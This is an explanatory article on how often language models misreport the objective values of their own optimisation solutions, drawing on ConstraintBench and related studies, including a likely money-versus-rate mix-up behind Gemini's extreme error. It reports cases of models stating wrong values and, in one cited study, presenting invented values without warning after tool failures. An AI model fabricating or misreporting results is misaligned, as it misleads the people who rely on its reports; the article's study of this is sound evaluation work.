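# Self-reported objective values from language models: how often they are wrong, and why unit errors matter

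## What is a self-reported objective value, and what is it checked against?

A self-reported objective value is the figure that a language model gives for the quality of its own solution to an optimisation problem. An optimisation problem asks for the best choice that a set of rules allows, for example the cheapest delivery plan or the investment with the highest expected return. Models often report a value, such as a total cost or a rate of return, along with their solution. A short program can recalculate this value from the solution and the problem's data, and the result does not always match the model's figure.

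A wrong reported value can do harm even when the plan is sound. A manager may choose between two plans by their reported costs, and some automated systems keep or discard a model's work based on the value the model reports. To measure how wrong a reported value is, we can compare it with either the plan's actual value or the best value any plan could have.

### A small portfolio problem

An investor has $100,000 to divide among three funds. The expected annual return is 2% on a bond fund, 6% on a fund of large companies and 10% on a fund of emerging-market companies. The emerging-market fund is the riskiest, so the investor will put at most half of the money into it.

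*Optimization Problems*, a textbook appendix, lists three basic elements of any such problem: variables, constraints and an objective. The decision variables here are the fractions of the money that go into each fund: x₁ into bonds, x₂ into large companies and x₃ into emerging markets. The constraint is the investor's limit, x₃ ≤ 0.5. (The fractions must also add up to 1, and none can be negative, which only means that the investor places the whole sum and does not bet against any fund.) The objective is the quantity to make as large as possible, in this case the expected return of the whole portfolio:

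f(x) = 0.02x₁ + 0.06x₂ + 0.10x₃

A solution is feasible if it satisfies every constraint. Putting 20% into bonds and 40% into each of the other funds is feasible, and the formula gives 0.068, or $6,800 a year. Putting everything into emerging markets would give 0.10, but the investor can't choose that because it breaks the limit.

The optimum is the best value that a feasible solution can reach. In this example, we can find it by common sense. Each dollar earns most in emerging markets, so the investor fills that fund up to the limit and puts the other half into large companies. The return is 0.5 × 0.06 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.08. Problems with hundreds of variables and interlocking rules need a solver, a program that searches for the optimum. Some solvers, including the commercial solver Gurobi, also prove that no feasible solution is better than the one they report as optimal. Tso, Schmittou and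 colleagues (2026) relied on Gurobi's proofs in *ConstraintBench*, which gave 200 optimisation tasks with known optima to language models that had no solver. Its portfolio tasks have the same general form as the example, with the model choosing how much capital each asset receives to try to maximise the expected return.

The objective may not be the figure a reader would expect. In Harry Markowitz's classic portfolio model, as presented in the finance textbook chapter *Overview of Optimization Models*, the objective combines the expected return with a penalty for risk. A language model that solved this problem and reported the expected return as the objective value would be reporting the wrong quantity, even if it had calculated the return correctly.

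### The reported value, the recomputed value and the optimum

The reported value, c, is the objective value the language model states. The recomputed value, t, is what a program gets when it puts the model's decision variables into the formula for the objective. The optimum, f*, is 0.08 in the example. Comparing c with t measures the accuracy of the report, and comparing t with f* measures the quality of the solution. Four possible answers to the investor's problem show how an answer can do well on one measure and badly on the other.

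| Bonds / large companies / emerging markets | c | t | f* | Report | Solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% / 50% / 50% | 0.183 | 0.08 | 0.08 | More than double the true value | Best possible |
| 50% / 50% / 0% | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.08 | Exact | Feasible, half the best return |
| 50% / 50% / 0% | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.08 | Double the true value | Feasible, half the best return |
| 0% / 0% / 100% | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.08 | Exact | Breaks the limit |

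The answer with c = 0.183 gives a good solution but misreports its value. The investor holds the best portfolio available but expects it to earn more than twice what it will. The ratio of reported to true value comes from a real case. On one of the tasks of Tso and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-5.2-pro produced a correct assignment and reported an objective value about 2.3 times the true one.

The answer with c = t = 0.04 is the reverse case, a poor solution whose value is reported correctly. The usual measure of solution quality is the optimality gap, which Tso and colleagues define as the solution's value minus the optimum, divided by the absolute value of the optimum, with the sign reversed for maximization problems. Here the gap is (0.08 − 0.04) / 0.08, or 50%. In the facility-location tasks, where a model decides which sites to open and which customers each will serve, the models produced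 102 feasible solutions. The median solution cost 9.41% more than the optimum and the closest cost 0.80% more, and reporting those costs correctly would not make the solutions any better.

Comparing c directly with f*, without checking t, can miss decisions that fall short of the optimum. In the answer that reports 0.08 for a portfolio worth 0.04, the reported value matches the optimum, but the portfolio is worth only half that. *Right Answers, Costly Models* (2026), a study of optimisation programs written by language models, states the rule that if a task asks for decisions, the decisions themselves must satisfy the constraints and reach the required quality, and stating the optimal value alone is not enough.

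A recomputed value also exists for a solution that breaks the rules, as the all-emerging-markets portfolio shows. Its report is accurate and its t is higher than f*. A value clearly better than a proven optimum is a sure sign that the solution has broken a constraint, or that somebody has calculated the two numbers differently. (Very small excesses can come from the rounding in computer arithmetic, and Tso and colleagues count those as optimal.)

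A value equal to the optimum does not prove that every rule has been respected. Suppose the investor also wanted no more than 60% in large companies. The best portfolio has only 50% there, so the optimum stays at 0.08, and a model that overlooked the extra rule could still report the correct optimum. The same problem occurs in the related task where a language model writes the mathematical problem and a solver solves it. *Peering Inside the Black Box* (Refai and Ahmed, 2025) describes an aircraft-assignment problem in which a model's version had an optimality gap of zero although the model had correctly identified only half of the constraints. *OptArgus* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used experts to label thousands of such outputs. For some models, up to 31.1% of the outputs that matched the reference value still misrepresented the problem. A checker therefore has to test each constraint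 as well as recompute the objective.

### Measuring the discrepancy

The most familiar way to express the difference between c and t is as a percentage of the recomputed value:

discrepancy = |c − t| / |t| × 100

For the portfolio with c = 0.183 and t = 0.08, this gives about 129%. The vertical bars drop the sign, so a discrepancy of 50% could mean that the model reported either half the true value or one and a half times the true value.

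The scale factor, c/t, keeps the direction of the error. It is 1 when the report is exact, above 1 when a positive value is reported too high, and below 1 when it is reported too low. Its base-10 logarithm, the power to which 10 must be raised to give the scale factor, has the same size for errors by the same factor in either direction. It is 1 for a report ten times too high and -1 for a report that is a tenth of the true value.

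| Report | Discrepancy | Scale factor | Base-10 logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times too high | 9,900% | 100 | +2 |
| Twice the true value | 100% | 2 | +0.30 |
| Exact | 0% | 1 | 0 |
| Half the true value | 50% | 0.5 | −0.30 |
| 100 times too low | 99% | 0.01 | −2 |

The percentage column shows a larger error for a value that is too high than for one that is too low by the same factor. If a positive value is reported k times too high, the discrepancy is (k − 1) × 100, which has no upper limit, but if it is reported k times too low, the discrepancy is (1 − 1/k) × 100, which is always below 100. For a true value of 0.08, a report of 8 has a 9,900% error and a report of 0.0008 has a 99% error, though both are off by a factor of 100. A report 100 times too low therefore has a slightly smaller percentage error than one that is double the true value.

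Forecasters have known for years that percentage error penalizes overestimates more than underestimates. Morley, Brito and Welling, in *Measures of Model Performance Based On the Log Accuracy Ratio*, give the example of a forecast of 1,000 for a true value of 500, which is an error of 100%, and a forecast of 500 for a true value of 1,000, which is an error of only 50%. Tofallis (2021), in *A better measure of relative prediction accuracy for model selection*, shows that people who pick a forecasting method by its average percentage error systematically pick methods whose predictions are too low. Both papers recommend using the logarithm of the ratio of forecast to true value instead. Ranking language models by the percentage error in their reported values would likewise favor models that habitually understate.

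The logarithm also helps identify unit errors, because many conversion factors are powers of ten and so give whole numbers. Reporting a cost in cents instead of dollars gives exactly +2, and reporting a figure in thousands instead of single units gives −3. A whole number only suggests a unit error, since an arithmetic mistake can also produce one, and some unit errors don't give whole numbers (reporting minutes instead of hours gives about +1.78).

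The percentage is undefined when t is zero, and the logarithm is undefined unless c and t are both non-zero and have the same sign. That condition is safe to assume for a delivery distance, but not for a profit, which may turn out to be a loss. If a model reports a profit of $5,000 on a plan that loses $5,000, the discrepancy is 200% but the logarithm is undefined, so an analyst has to list sign errors separately.

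A common way to handle zeros is to add 1 to both numbers before dividing. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) does this for models' predictions of how many people complete educational programmes, where 209 of 608 true counts were zero. This is reasonable for counts of people but would be a bad choice for rates of return. With c = 8 and t = 0.08, a hundredfold error, the adjusted ratio is 9/1.08, and its base-10 logarithm is about 0.92 instead of 2. The result would also change if both numbers were converted to another unit, which is a drawback when looking for unit errors.

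A single number can misrepresent the errors across many reports. Morley and colleagues consider six errors of 5, 3, 10, 2, 5 and 120%. Their mean is about 24%, but it falls to about 9% if the largest error is cut from 120% to 30%. The median is 5% in both cases. The median therefore describes the typical report but barely reflects a rare enormous error, while one such error can dominate the mean. *SAILOR* (2026), which tests a question-asking system on optimisation problems with missing figures, caps each objective error at 100% before taking the mean, so a report of double the true value counts the same as one 10,000 times the true value. *SAILOR* acknowledges that the cap hides the largest errors and also gives the share of answers within 1%, 5% and 10% of the benchmark value. For reported objective values, where the largest errors may matter most, the median, the maximum and the number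 of discrepant reports are more useful together than any average.

### Where a reported number comes from

Two identical wrong figures can have different histories, and the history determines what would have prevented the error.

A model may calculate the objective value in its own text. For the investor's portfolio, it might write 0.5 × 0.06 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.08, or state a total without showing any working. The models that Tso and colleagues tested had to produce the value this way, because they returned their decisions in a single reply without a solver or feedback. A discrepancy can come from an arithmetic error, the choice of unit, or a total left over from an earlier draft of the plan.

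A model may instead relay a number from a tool, a program it can call while it works. The tool then does the arithmetic, and the weak point is copying the result. Zhang, Chundur and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Same Simulation, Different Evidence*, using a chemistry simulator and 158 multiple-choice questions. In one run, the simulator wrote the acidity of a solution as 2.751 in its main report and as 2.75065 in a separate file that the model had asked for. GPT-5.1 read only the longer number, cut off the last digits without rounding, and answered 2.750. When the report was stored as a file, GPT-5.2 chose the cut-off value in 26 of the 35 cases where doing so led to a wrong option. Zhang and colleagues re-ran all 11,007 simulator calls to check whether the model's simulation had produced the right value, whether the model had then seen it, and whether the model had answered with it.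 GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 produced the right value in their simulations about as often whichever way the report reached them, so better arithmetic would not have helped, but an instruction to answer from the main report did help.

Relaying can also fail when a tool returns no usable value. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) tested what Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older Google model, told the user when tools returned unusable results. Under a prompt typical of deployed systems, about 14% of its replies presented a value without warning, either an invented one or the unusable content itself. This happened when the tool's reply was marked as successful but the value was missing or garbled, and never when the reply carried an error status. A solver that ran out of time and returned an empty field under a success message would create the same conditions, and the objective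 value in the model's answer might then not come from any calculation.

The number may also come straight from an outside program, with the solver's or checker's output shown to the reader without the model retyping it. This removes copying errors, but it does not by itself make the number a recomputed value in the sense of t, because the language model may have written the program. Li and colleagues include misreported outputs among the faults they look for in model-written solver code. For example, a script can find the right optimum and then print the wrong variable. For ConstraintBench, Tso and colleagues used a separate verifier that takes only the model's decisions and applies the same objective formula as the solver that found the optimum, so errors in c do not affect t.

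## How often do reported values differ from recomputed ones?

In ConstraintBench, the main published measurement, six language models gave 1,200 answers to optimisation problems. In 150 cases (12.5%), the reported value did not match the recomputed one. For five of the six models, at least half of the wrong values were off by more than 9%. The benchmark dates from February 2026, and the models it tested are now several generations old. Researchers have published related measurements since then, but nobody appears to have repeated this one on the leading models of late 2026.

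### How ConstraintBench works

The benchmark has 20 tasks in each of ten domains: production mix, facility location, order fulfillment, shift scheduling, job-shop scheduling, portfolio choice, bin packing, vehicle routing, project planning and crew assignment. Each task describes a business situation in ordinary English and gives all the data and rules. The model must return a complete plan in a fixed format without using a solver.

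In one facility-location task, an invented group of car dealerships must decide which parts centers to open. The objective is to minimize total cost. Each dealership needs exactly one open center within 50 distance units. One candidate, GearPoint Central, has a fixed cost of $42,000 plus $3.60 per unit supplied. A contract requires the group to keep this center open, and a union rule prevents the group from running two of the other centers at the same time.

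Suppose a model's plan has GearPoint Central supply two dealerships that need 70 and 60 units. This part of the plan costs $42,000 + $3.60 × 130 = $42,468. A model that left out the cost per unit would report $42,000 for the same part.

The verifier reads the decisions from the model's reply, tests them against every constraint, recomputes the objective, and compares the result with the optimum that Gurobi proved. A feasible solution within 0.1% of the optimum counts as optimal. This score does not depend on the objective value the model reports, so Tso and colleagues could study the reported values separately.

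Tso and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2-pro, GPT-5.2 and o4-mini, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview. Each model answered each task once, at temperature 0, a setting that makes a model pick its most probable next word instead of drawing one at random. When they reran 20 randomly chosen tasks, the outputs were identical. That makes the results repeatable, but it doesn't show how often the same model would misreport if a task's wording or numbers changed slightly.

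Tso and colleagues work at Haladir, a startup that builds solver-based training environments for AI labs and combines solvers with language models for logistics and manufacturing companies. They therefore have a commercial interest in showing that models need outside checks. A program compared the reported and recomputed values, which leaves little room for judgment in individual cases, but they chose the tasks and decided what counted as a discrepancy.

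### The results for each model

The table gives the number of discrepant reports for each model and the size of the errors. The 95% intervals are calculated from the counts with a standard formula (Wilson's) and do not appear in the paper. They give the range of underlying rates compatible with each count if the 200 tasks were a random sample of similar tasks.

| Model | Discrepant reports out of 200 | Share (95% interval) | Median error | Largest error |
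|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20 | 10% (7–15%) | 12.8% | 104.5% |
| GPT-5.2-pro | 22 | 11% (7–16%) | 13.7% | 128.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 24 | 12% (8–17%) | 10.6% | 125.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 | 12% (8–17%) | 9.4% | 107.0% |
| o4-mini | 26 | 13% (9–18%) | 3.8% | 129.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 34 | 17% (12–23%) | 20.9% | 9,999,900% |

These counts do not support a ranking. Five of the models have 20 to 26 discrepancies, which is too close to separate them. Gemini 3 Pro Preview has 34, and in a simple test against Claude Opus 4.6, which has 20, chance alone would produce a difference this large about 4% of the time. But this is the widest gap among 15 pairs of models, and with that many pairs, one can easily look unusual. If all six models had the same underlying rate, their counts would still spread out at least this much in more than a third of such experiments.

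All the models answered the same 200 tasks, so a better comparison would match their results task by task. Suppose Gemini misreported on every task where Opus 4.6 did and on 14 more. Chance would produce such a one-sided result only about once in 8,000 times, so Gemini would clearly be the less accurate reporter. If the two models never misreported on the same task, chance would produce a split as uneven as 34 to 20 about 8% of the time, which is weak evidence of a difference. Tso and colleagues promised to release the benchmark and its evaluation code, but the task-by-task results needed to show which case is closer to the truth do not appear to be public.

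If the models tend to fail on the same tasks, the 1,200 answers are not independent, so the overall figure of 12.5% is also a less certain estimate of the true rate for similar tasks than it would be with 1,200 independent trials.

The median errors almost certainly cover only the tasks with discrepancies, though Tso and colleagues do not state which tasks they used. Every model had at least 166 tasks without a discrepancy, so a median over all 200 would be zero or close to it. On this reading, half of GPT-5.2-pro's 22 wrong reports were off by 13.7% or more. At least 62 of the 1,000 answers from the five models other than o4-mini had reported values that were off by 9.4% or more.

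Errors of this size are large compared with the differences between good and mediocre plans. The median optimality gap among feasible solutions was 1.11% in the portfolio tasks and 9.85% in vehicle routing, the domain with the largest median gap. A 10% error in a plan's favor would therefore make the typical feasible plan in any of the ten domains look better than the optimum.

The largest errors are far above the medians. GPT-5.2-pro's largest error was on a correct assignment, whose value it reported as about 2.3 times the true one. The other models' largest errors are also above 100%, which means that each reported value was either more than double the true one or had the wrong sign. If only the sign is wrong, the error is exactly 200%, so no model except Gemini made that mistake. Li and colleagues describe the same mistake in solver code written by language models, where a program may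 negate the objective to turn a maximization problem into a minimization problem and then print the result without changing the sign back.

Gemini's largest error was a reported value 100,000 times too high. Tso and colleagues attribute several of Gemini's outliers to portfolio tasks in which the model gave returns as percentages instead of decimals. Its median error was 20.9%, so many of its other errors were much smaller.

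### Reporting a value and finding a good solution

The same models did much worse at solving the problems than at reporting the value of their solutions. Depending on the model, 83% to 90% of answers had no recorded discrepancy, but only 44.5% to 65.0% were feasible. In all, 647 of the 1,200 answers (54%) were feasible, and 205 (17%) were also within 0.1% of the optimum. No model met both conditions on more than 30.5% of its tasks.

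Calculating the value of a plan is a much smaller job than finding a good one. The model only has to put its own decisions into a formula and do the arithmetic, whereas finding a good plan means searching a very large number of possible plans while keeping track of every rule. In facility location, most solutions were feasible, but none came within 0.1% of the optimum. Tso and colleagues suggest that the models opened cheap facilities and assigned nearby customers to them, which gives a workable plan but misses the exact trade-off between fixed costs, variable costs and capacity.

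A plan that breaks the rules can still come with an accurate value, as with the investor's all-emerging-markets portfolio. In the project-planning tasks, the models often allowed less time for a task than it needed, and only 10 of 120 solutions were feasible. A schedule with this fault still has a finishing date, which a model could report correctly.

If the discrepancy counts cover infeasible solutions, many of those solutions must have come with an accurate value. Of the 1,200 answers, 22 contained no readable solution and 150 had a discrepancy, which leaves 1,028 with accurate values. Only 647 solutions were feasible, so at least 381 infeasible ones would have come with an accurate value. An accurate value would then be poor evidence that a solution is feasible.

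The two abilities may still be related. A model that misunderstands a problem might both break a constraint and calculate the wrong quantity. The published totals can't show how often this happens, because they don't count the answers that both broke a constraint and reported the wrong value.

### Details missing from the paper

The paper does not say whether the counts include infeasible solutions, and this is its most important omission. Its table gives each count out of 200, which suggests that Tso and colleagues compared all the answers they could. But if they compared only the feasible solutions, the denominator should be 647 and the discrepancy rate is 23%, nearly twice as high.

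Even if the figures covered every readable answer, they would not show how often a feasible plan has a wrong value. That rate could be anywhere from almost zero, if nearly all the discrepancies are in infeasible plans, to 23%, if they are all in feasible ones. For a company that automatically discards infeasible plans, this rate matters more than the 12.5%.

Some infeasible answers may have no recomputed value. In the bin-packing tasks, the models often put items into bins that did not exist, and these errors account for most of the 691 violations in that domain. A verifier might ignore the items in a nonexistent bin, count the bin anyway, or return no value. Tso and colleagues do not state which of these happened or whether such answers could count as discrepant.

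The 22 unreadable answers have a smaller effect. They contain no reported value to check, but the table still divides by 200 for every model. In 18 of them, the model used its whole output allowance on reasoning and never gave a structured answer. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 13 of the 22, so its 20 discrepancies came from 187 readable answers, which raises its rate from 10% to 10.7%. This removes most of its lead over GPT-5.2-pro, whose rate is 11% if all of its answers were readable. The tasks with missing answers may also have been unusually difficult, since the model reasoned about them for so long. If so, the rate for Opus 4.6 leaves out some of the tasks on which it was most likely to misreport.

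Tso and colleagues also do not say how different two values had to be to count as discrepant. In the parts-center example, leaving out the cost per unit gives a report that is 1.1% too low, which would be a discrepancy with a tolerance of 0.1% but not with a tolerance of 5%. The median error among o4-mini's discrepancies was 3.8%, which implies that the tolerance was no larger than that. The choice of tolerance could affect the models differently. A tolerance of 5% would remove at least half of o4-mini's 26 cases and might give it the lowest count of all.

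Rounding the decisions can also cause small discrepancies. If the investor in the portfolio example splits the money equally among the three funds, the portfolio returns exactly 6%. A model that writes each share as 0.33 and reports 6% has given the correct return for the intended portfolio, but a program that uses the written shares gets 5.94%. The difference is about 1% of the recomputed value.

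Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ORSMT*, avoid treating a rounded solution as a false report by stating a tolerance for the decisions as well as for the value. Their system checks optimisation models written by language models, including the solution and value that the generated program returns. It accepts a reported value if some feasible solution is close enough to the reported decisions and has an objective value close enough to the reported one. It then tests separately whether any feasible solution is clearly better. Other researchers can apply the same rule because the tolerance is stated.

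The published figures also omit the direction of the errors, so they don't show whether the errors tended to make the models' plans look better or worse. That depends on the objective as well as the direction, since an overstated cost makes a plan look worse and an overstated return makes it look better. The largest errors are not a reliable guide to the direction of the rest. Every model's largest error is above 100%, and understating a positive value never produces an error that large, so some models could have understated values by factors of 100 or 1,000 without it showing in the published figures.

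Tso and colleagues do not report discrepancies by domain. Each domain has 20 tasks, so Claude Opus 4.6's 20 discrepancies could be two in each domain or every task in a single domain. A logistics company would draw very different conclusions from these two patterns. For Gemini 3 Pro Preview, at least 14 of the 34 discrepancies must be outside the portfolio domain, since it has only 20 tasks.

### Other measurements and newer models

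Models can be much more accurate when they only have to copy a figure. *FIDES-Live* (Tian, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested this with ten models that traded cryptocurrencies using simulated money and real market prices. After each round, a model received a record of its account and had to restate its cash, total account value, holdings and number of completed orders. The cash and total value had to be correct to within one cent, on an account that started with $10,000.

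Of 7,265 reports, 6,597 (90.8%) passed. Of the 668 failures, 397 were empty, cut off or in an unreadable format, and 271 were readable but had missing or incorrect information. Pass rates varied so much between the ten models that the overall rate is not typical of any of them. DeepSeek V3.2 passed only 14% of the time and Claude Haiku 4.5 passed 83% of the time, and together they account for 665 of the failures. The other eight models, which range from the older GPT-4.1 mini to GPT-5.4, had three failures in total.

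Some of DeepSeek's failures involved the number of completed orders rather than money. In one report, it copied the cash and account value exactly but stated that two orders had gone through when none had. A program that checked only the account value would have missed this error. In another round without orders, it reported 1,584,655,368 completed orders.

Tian and colleagues tested how well models copy a value, while the models in ConstraintBench had to calculate it. The copying results suggest that having a program do the calculation could remove most of the errors for many models, as long as the program calculates the right quantity and the model reads the right line of its output. Li and colleagues warn that a program can also print an outdated value, such as one from before the solver finished, and a model that copied it correctly would still misreport its solution.

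Newer models usually work in this way on difficult optimisation problems. *OR-License* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 31 tasks based on paid consulting projects. The models could write and run code and ask a simulated client for missing information, and each attempted every task five times. The share of feasible results ranged from 45% for Hy3 to 88% for Grok 4.6, with 77% for Claude Opus 5 and 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The highest shares are well above the 65% reached by the best model in ConstraintBench, but OR-License used different tasks and gave the models tools, so the comparison does not show how much the models themselves improved.

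Wang and colleagues recompute the objective from the submitted decisions with a program that the model cannot see. Their main results cover feasibility and solution quality, and they do not compare the recomputed values with any that the models stated. Such a comparison would need little extra work, since the models would only have to state an objective value with each submission and the existing program could check it.

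Some newer models have badly misjudged their own work. *AgentTime* (2026) asked models to predict their scores on programming tests they could not see, and Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overestimated theirs by an average of 20 percentage points. But a model that is bad at predicting a hidden score can still be good at adding up the cost of a plan it has just written. The discrepancy rate for the leading models of late 2026 could be much lower than 12.5%, especially when they use code, but no one appears to have published a measurement of it.

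## Does mixing up percentages and decimals explain the largest errors?

Confusing percentages with decimals does not fully explain the largest errors, because writing a return as a percentage makes the number only 100 times too large. The one example Tso and colleagues give is 1,000 times too large, and the largest error they recorded is a factor of 100,000. Both could come from the same kind of mistake, in which a model reports the money a portfolio would earn instead of its rate of return. The published figures fit this explanation but do not prove it.

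### The example and the maximum

According to Tso and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro Preview gave returns as percentages instead of decimals on several portfolio tasks. In their example, it reported 105.7 for a true return of 0.1057. But 0.1057 is 10.57%, so switching to percentages alone would have produced 10.57, a tenth of the value it reported.

The example may contain a typing error, with 105.7 written instead of 10.57. The paper also gives an inflation factor of 1,000, which matches 105.7 and not 10.57, but Tso and colleagues could have calculated that factor from a mistyped number. Investors sometimes quote performance as the final value of an initial 100, but that doesn't explain the figure, because a return of 0.1057 would then be 110.57, not 105.7.

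A typing error in the example would not affect the maximum, which has its own entry in the results. A discrepancy of 9,999,900% means that the difference between the reported value c and the recomputed value t is 99,999 times the size of t. Two scale factors satisfy this:

c/t = 1 + 99,999 = 100,000

c/t = 1 − 99,999 = −99,998

The second explanation would require both a wrong sign and a factor that matches no known conversion, so the first is almost certainly right. Mixing up a percentage and a decimal would, by itself, have produced a discrepancy of only 9,900%.

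The table of results does not appear to contain a percentage mistake of its own. If every error had been multiplied by 100 once too often, the true scale factor would be about 1,000.99, which is not a natural conversion either. The entry for GPT-5.2-pro is also on the right scale. Its 128.9% error corresponds to a factor of 2.289, and the paper describes that report as 2.3 times the true value.

The maximum also suggests that Gemini calculated the value of its plan correctly and then reported it on the wrong scale. Tso and colleagues give the figure to one decimal place, so the scale factor lies within 0.0005 of 100,000. A model that had left out an asset or added up the returns wrongly would almost never be off by a factor so close to a power of ten. Tso and colleagues do not say which task this was, but it was probably a portfolio task, since they describe Gemini's outliers as occurring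 there.

### Which mistakes give factors of 1,000 and 100,000?

The table shows what a model might report for a true return of 0.1057 if it used the wrong unit or the wrong quantity.

| What the model reports | Reported value | Scale factor | Discrepancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage | 10.57 | 100 | 9,900% |
| Parts per thousand | 105.7 | 1,000 | 99,900% |
| Basis points | 1,057 | 10,000 | 999,900% |
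| Percentage, converted twice | 1,057 | 10,000 | 999,900% |
| Money earned on capital of 1,000 | 105.7 | 1,000 | 99,900% |
| Money earned on capital of 100,000 | 10,570 | 100,000 | 9,999,900% |

A basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point, and people in finance often use it for small changes in rates. *FinMTM* (2026), a benchmark of financial reasoning that includes questions about charts, lists inconsistent conversions between percentages and basis points among the errors in models' low-scoring answers. But basis points alone cannot explain Gemini's errors. Converting between decimals, percentages and basis points multiplies or divides by 100 or 10,000, so any combination of these conversions gives an even power of ten. The factors 1,000 and 100,000 are odd powers (10³ and 10⁵), so at least one other mistake must be involved.

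Parts per thousand would fit the example, but investors rarely use them for returns, and they don't explain the maximum.

Two different mistakes could have combined. Suppose a task lists an investor's capital in thousands of dollars, but the model calculates the profit in dollars. If the profit is $105,700 and the capital is listed as 1,000, meaning $1,000,000, the true return is 0.1057. The model might instead divide 105,700 by 1,000 and get 105.7, which is 1,000 times too large. If it also converted that answer to a percentage, it would report 10,570, which is 100,000 times too large. The mix-up over thousands would then explain the example, and the additional percentage error would explain the maximum.

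The simpler explanation is that Gemini reported an amount of money rather than a rate. "Return" can mean either the profit or the profit divided by the capital, and in the portfolio tasks the model decides how much capital each asset receives. The investor with $100,000 who puts 20% into bonds and 40% into each of the other two funds can expect to earn $6,800, a rate of 0.068. If a model reported 6,800 where the program uses 0.068, the discrepancy would be exactly 9,999,900%, the same as Gemini's maximum. This mistake multiplies the rate by the capital, so with capital of 1,000 it would turn 0.1057 into 105.7.

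This explanation requires only one misunderstanding and two tasks with different round amounts of capital, and round amounts are common in invented business problems. It is also consistent with an exact maximum, because multiplying a correctly calculated rate by the capital leaves the rate's digits unchanged.

Other researchers have noticed similar mistakes in financial questions. *Fin-RATE* (2026), a benchmark based on US companies' regulatory filings, lists confusion between ratios and absolute values as a unit and scale error. *Credit Cards, Confusion, Computation, and Consequences* (2026), a study of questions about credit-card agreements, describes models that calculated the wrong quantity, such as total interest instead of the total amount owed. Arithmetic errors affected only 14% of the questions there, and the most common fault was applying the wrong formula or contract rule. These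 findings make the explanation plausible, but they are not evidence about what Gemini did in ConstraintBench.

One reason to doubt the money explanation is that Tso and colleagues, who had access to the model's replies, described the errors as percentages. If Gemini wrote "105.7%" somewhere in its reply, that explanation would be wrong for that task. But they may have seen only a number, because they ran Gemini in a mode that returns answers as JSON, a data format in which a numerical field normally holds a number without a unit. A value of 105.7 in such a field could be a percentage, a sum in dollars or a sum in thousands of dollars.

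### Data that would settle the question

To find out which mistake Gemini made, someone would need the capital in each affected task, Gemini's decisions, and both values of the objective. If Gemini reported money, the scale factor would match the capital in every task, even when the capital was not a power of ten. A task with $75,000 to invest would give a factor of 75,000. If Gemini combined two conversions, the factor would stay at 1,000 or 100,000 whatever the capital was.

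This test would fail if the affected tasks all had capital of 1,000 or 100,000. The form of the decisions might then help. If a model lists its investments as $20,000, $40,000 and $40,000 and multiplies each by the asset's rate, it gets an amount of money unless it divides by the capital at the end, whereas listing them as 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4 gives a rate directly.

The wording of the tasks matters too. The paper prints a sample prompt for facility location, where the objective is a total cost and the prices are in dollars, but none for a portfolio task. If the portfolio tasks asked for the expected return as a decimal, Gemini ignored an instruction. If they asked only for "the expected return", a percentage or a dollar amount would be a reasonable answer, and the wording would explain part of the discrepancy.

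A model may pick one reading of an ambiguous question without mentioning the other. In *VerifiQuant*, Ko, Yeh and Lin (2026) tested this with Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older and smaller model from the same family. They took 20 financial questions and removed the detail that settled a convention, such as whether a rate is a percentage or a decimal, or whether payments fall at the start or the end of a period. When the model simply wrote and ran a program to find the answer, it gave a number without any warning for 95% of the questions. When the prompt told it to check for ambiguities and other problems first, it still gave a number without warning for 80%. Because the questions were designed to be ambiguous, these rates are a poor guide to how often this happens in ordinary use.

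The cause also determines whether a program could correct the value. A developer who accepted the percentage explanation might divide every suspiciously large return by 100. That would turn 105.7 into 1.057, which is still ten times too high. It could also make an error harder to spot. If a model reported 68 for a return of 0.068, dividing by 100 would give 0.68, which is extraordinarily high but not obviously impossible. If the model had reported an amount of money instead of a return, the developer would need to divide by the capital.

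Rejecting an implausible number is safer than guessing a correction. Ko and colleagues' system has a check that stops a loan calculation when the annual interest rate is 1.0 (100%) or higher, so it catches a rate of 6% entered as 6. The same limit on reported portfolio returns would catch 10.57, 105.7 and 10,570, even if nobody knew how the model arrived at them. It would miss a return of 0.4% reported as 0.4, because 0.4 could also mean 40%. When a loan rate below 1.0 could be read either way, the system is designed to ask the user which reading they meant.

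### How common could errors of this size be?

The largest errors for the other five models range from 104.5% to 129.3%. A value reported 100 times too high has an error of 9,900%, so none of these models made that mistake on any task in the comparison. None overstated a value by a factor of more than about 2.3, which also rules out reporting cents instead of dollars or minutes instead of hours.

The data could still contain errors in the other direction, where a task required a percentage and a model gave a decimal. Such an error would be only 99%, below every model's maximum, so it would not show up in the maximums.

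A value that is wrong by a factor of ten or more, in either direction, has an error of at least 90%. The median errors are far lower, between 3.8% and 20.9%. If those medians cover only the tasks with discrepancies, fewer than half of the discrepancies can be that large.

Claude Opus 4.6, for example, had 20 errors with a median of 12.8%. The median of 20 errors is normally the average of the tenth and eleventh smallest, so these two add up to 25.6% and neither can be larger than that. At least 11 of the errors were therefore much too small to be tenfold errors. The largest, 104.5%, wasn't one either, because it is too large for an understatement and too small for a tenfold overstatement. That leaves at most 8 errors by a factor of ten or more.

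The same reasoning gives an upper limit for each of the other models:

| Model | Discrepant reports | Most that could be wrong by a factor of ten or more |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20 | 8 |
| GPT-5.2-pro | 22 | 9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 24 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 | 10 |
| o4-mini | 26 | 11 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 34 | 16 |
| All six | 150 | 64 |

Large errors of scale therefore made up at most 43% of the discrepancies. The true share is probably much lower. A share of 43% would require 48 large understatements from the five models other than Gemini, and Tso and colleagues describe none. If the "several" outliers they mention for Gemini were only three, and no other model made such an error, the share would be 2%.

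These limits do not cover unit errors with small conversion factors. Giving a distance in kilometers instead of miles makes the number 61% too high, and the reverse makes it 38% too low. Such errors could explain some of the moderate discrepancies, although the one task printed in the paper avoids the problem by using unnamed "distance units".

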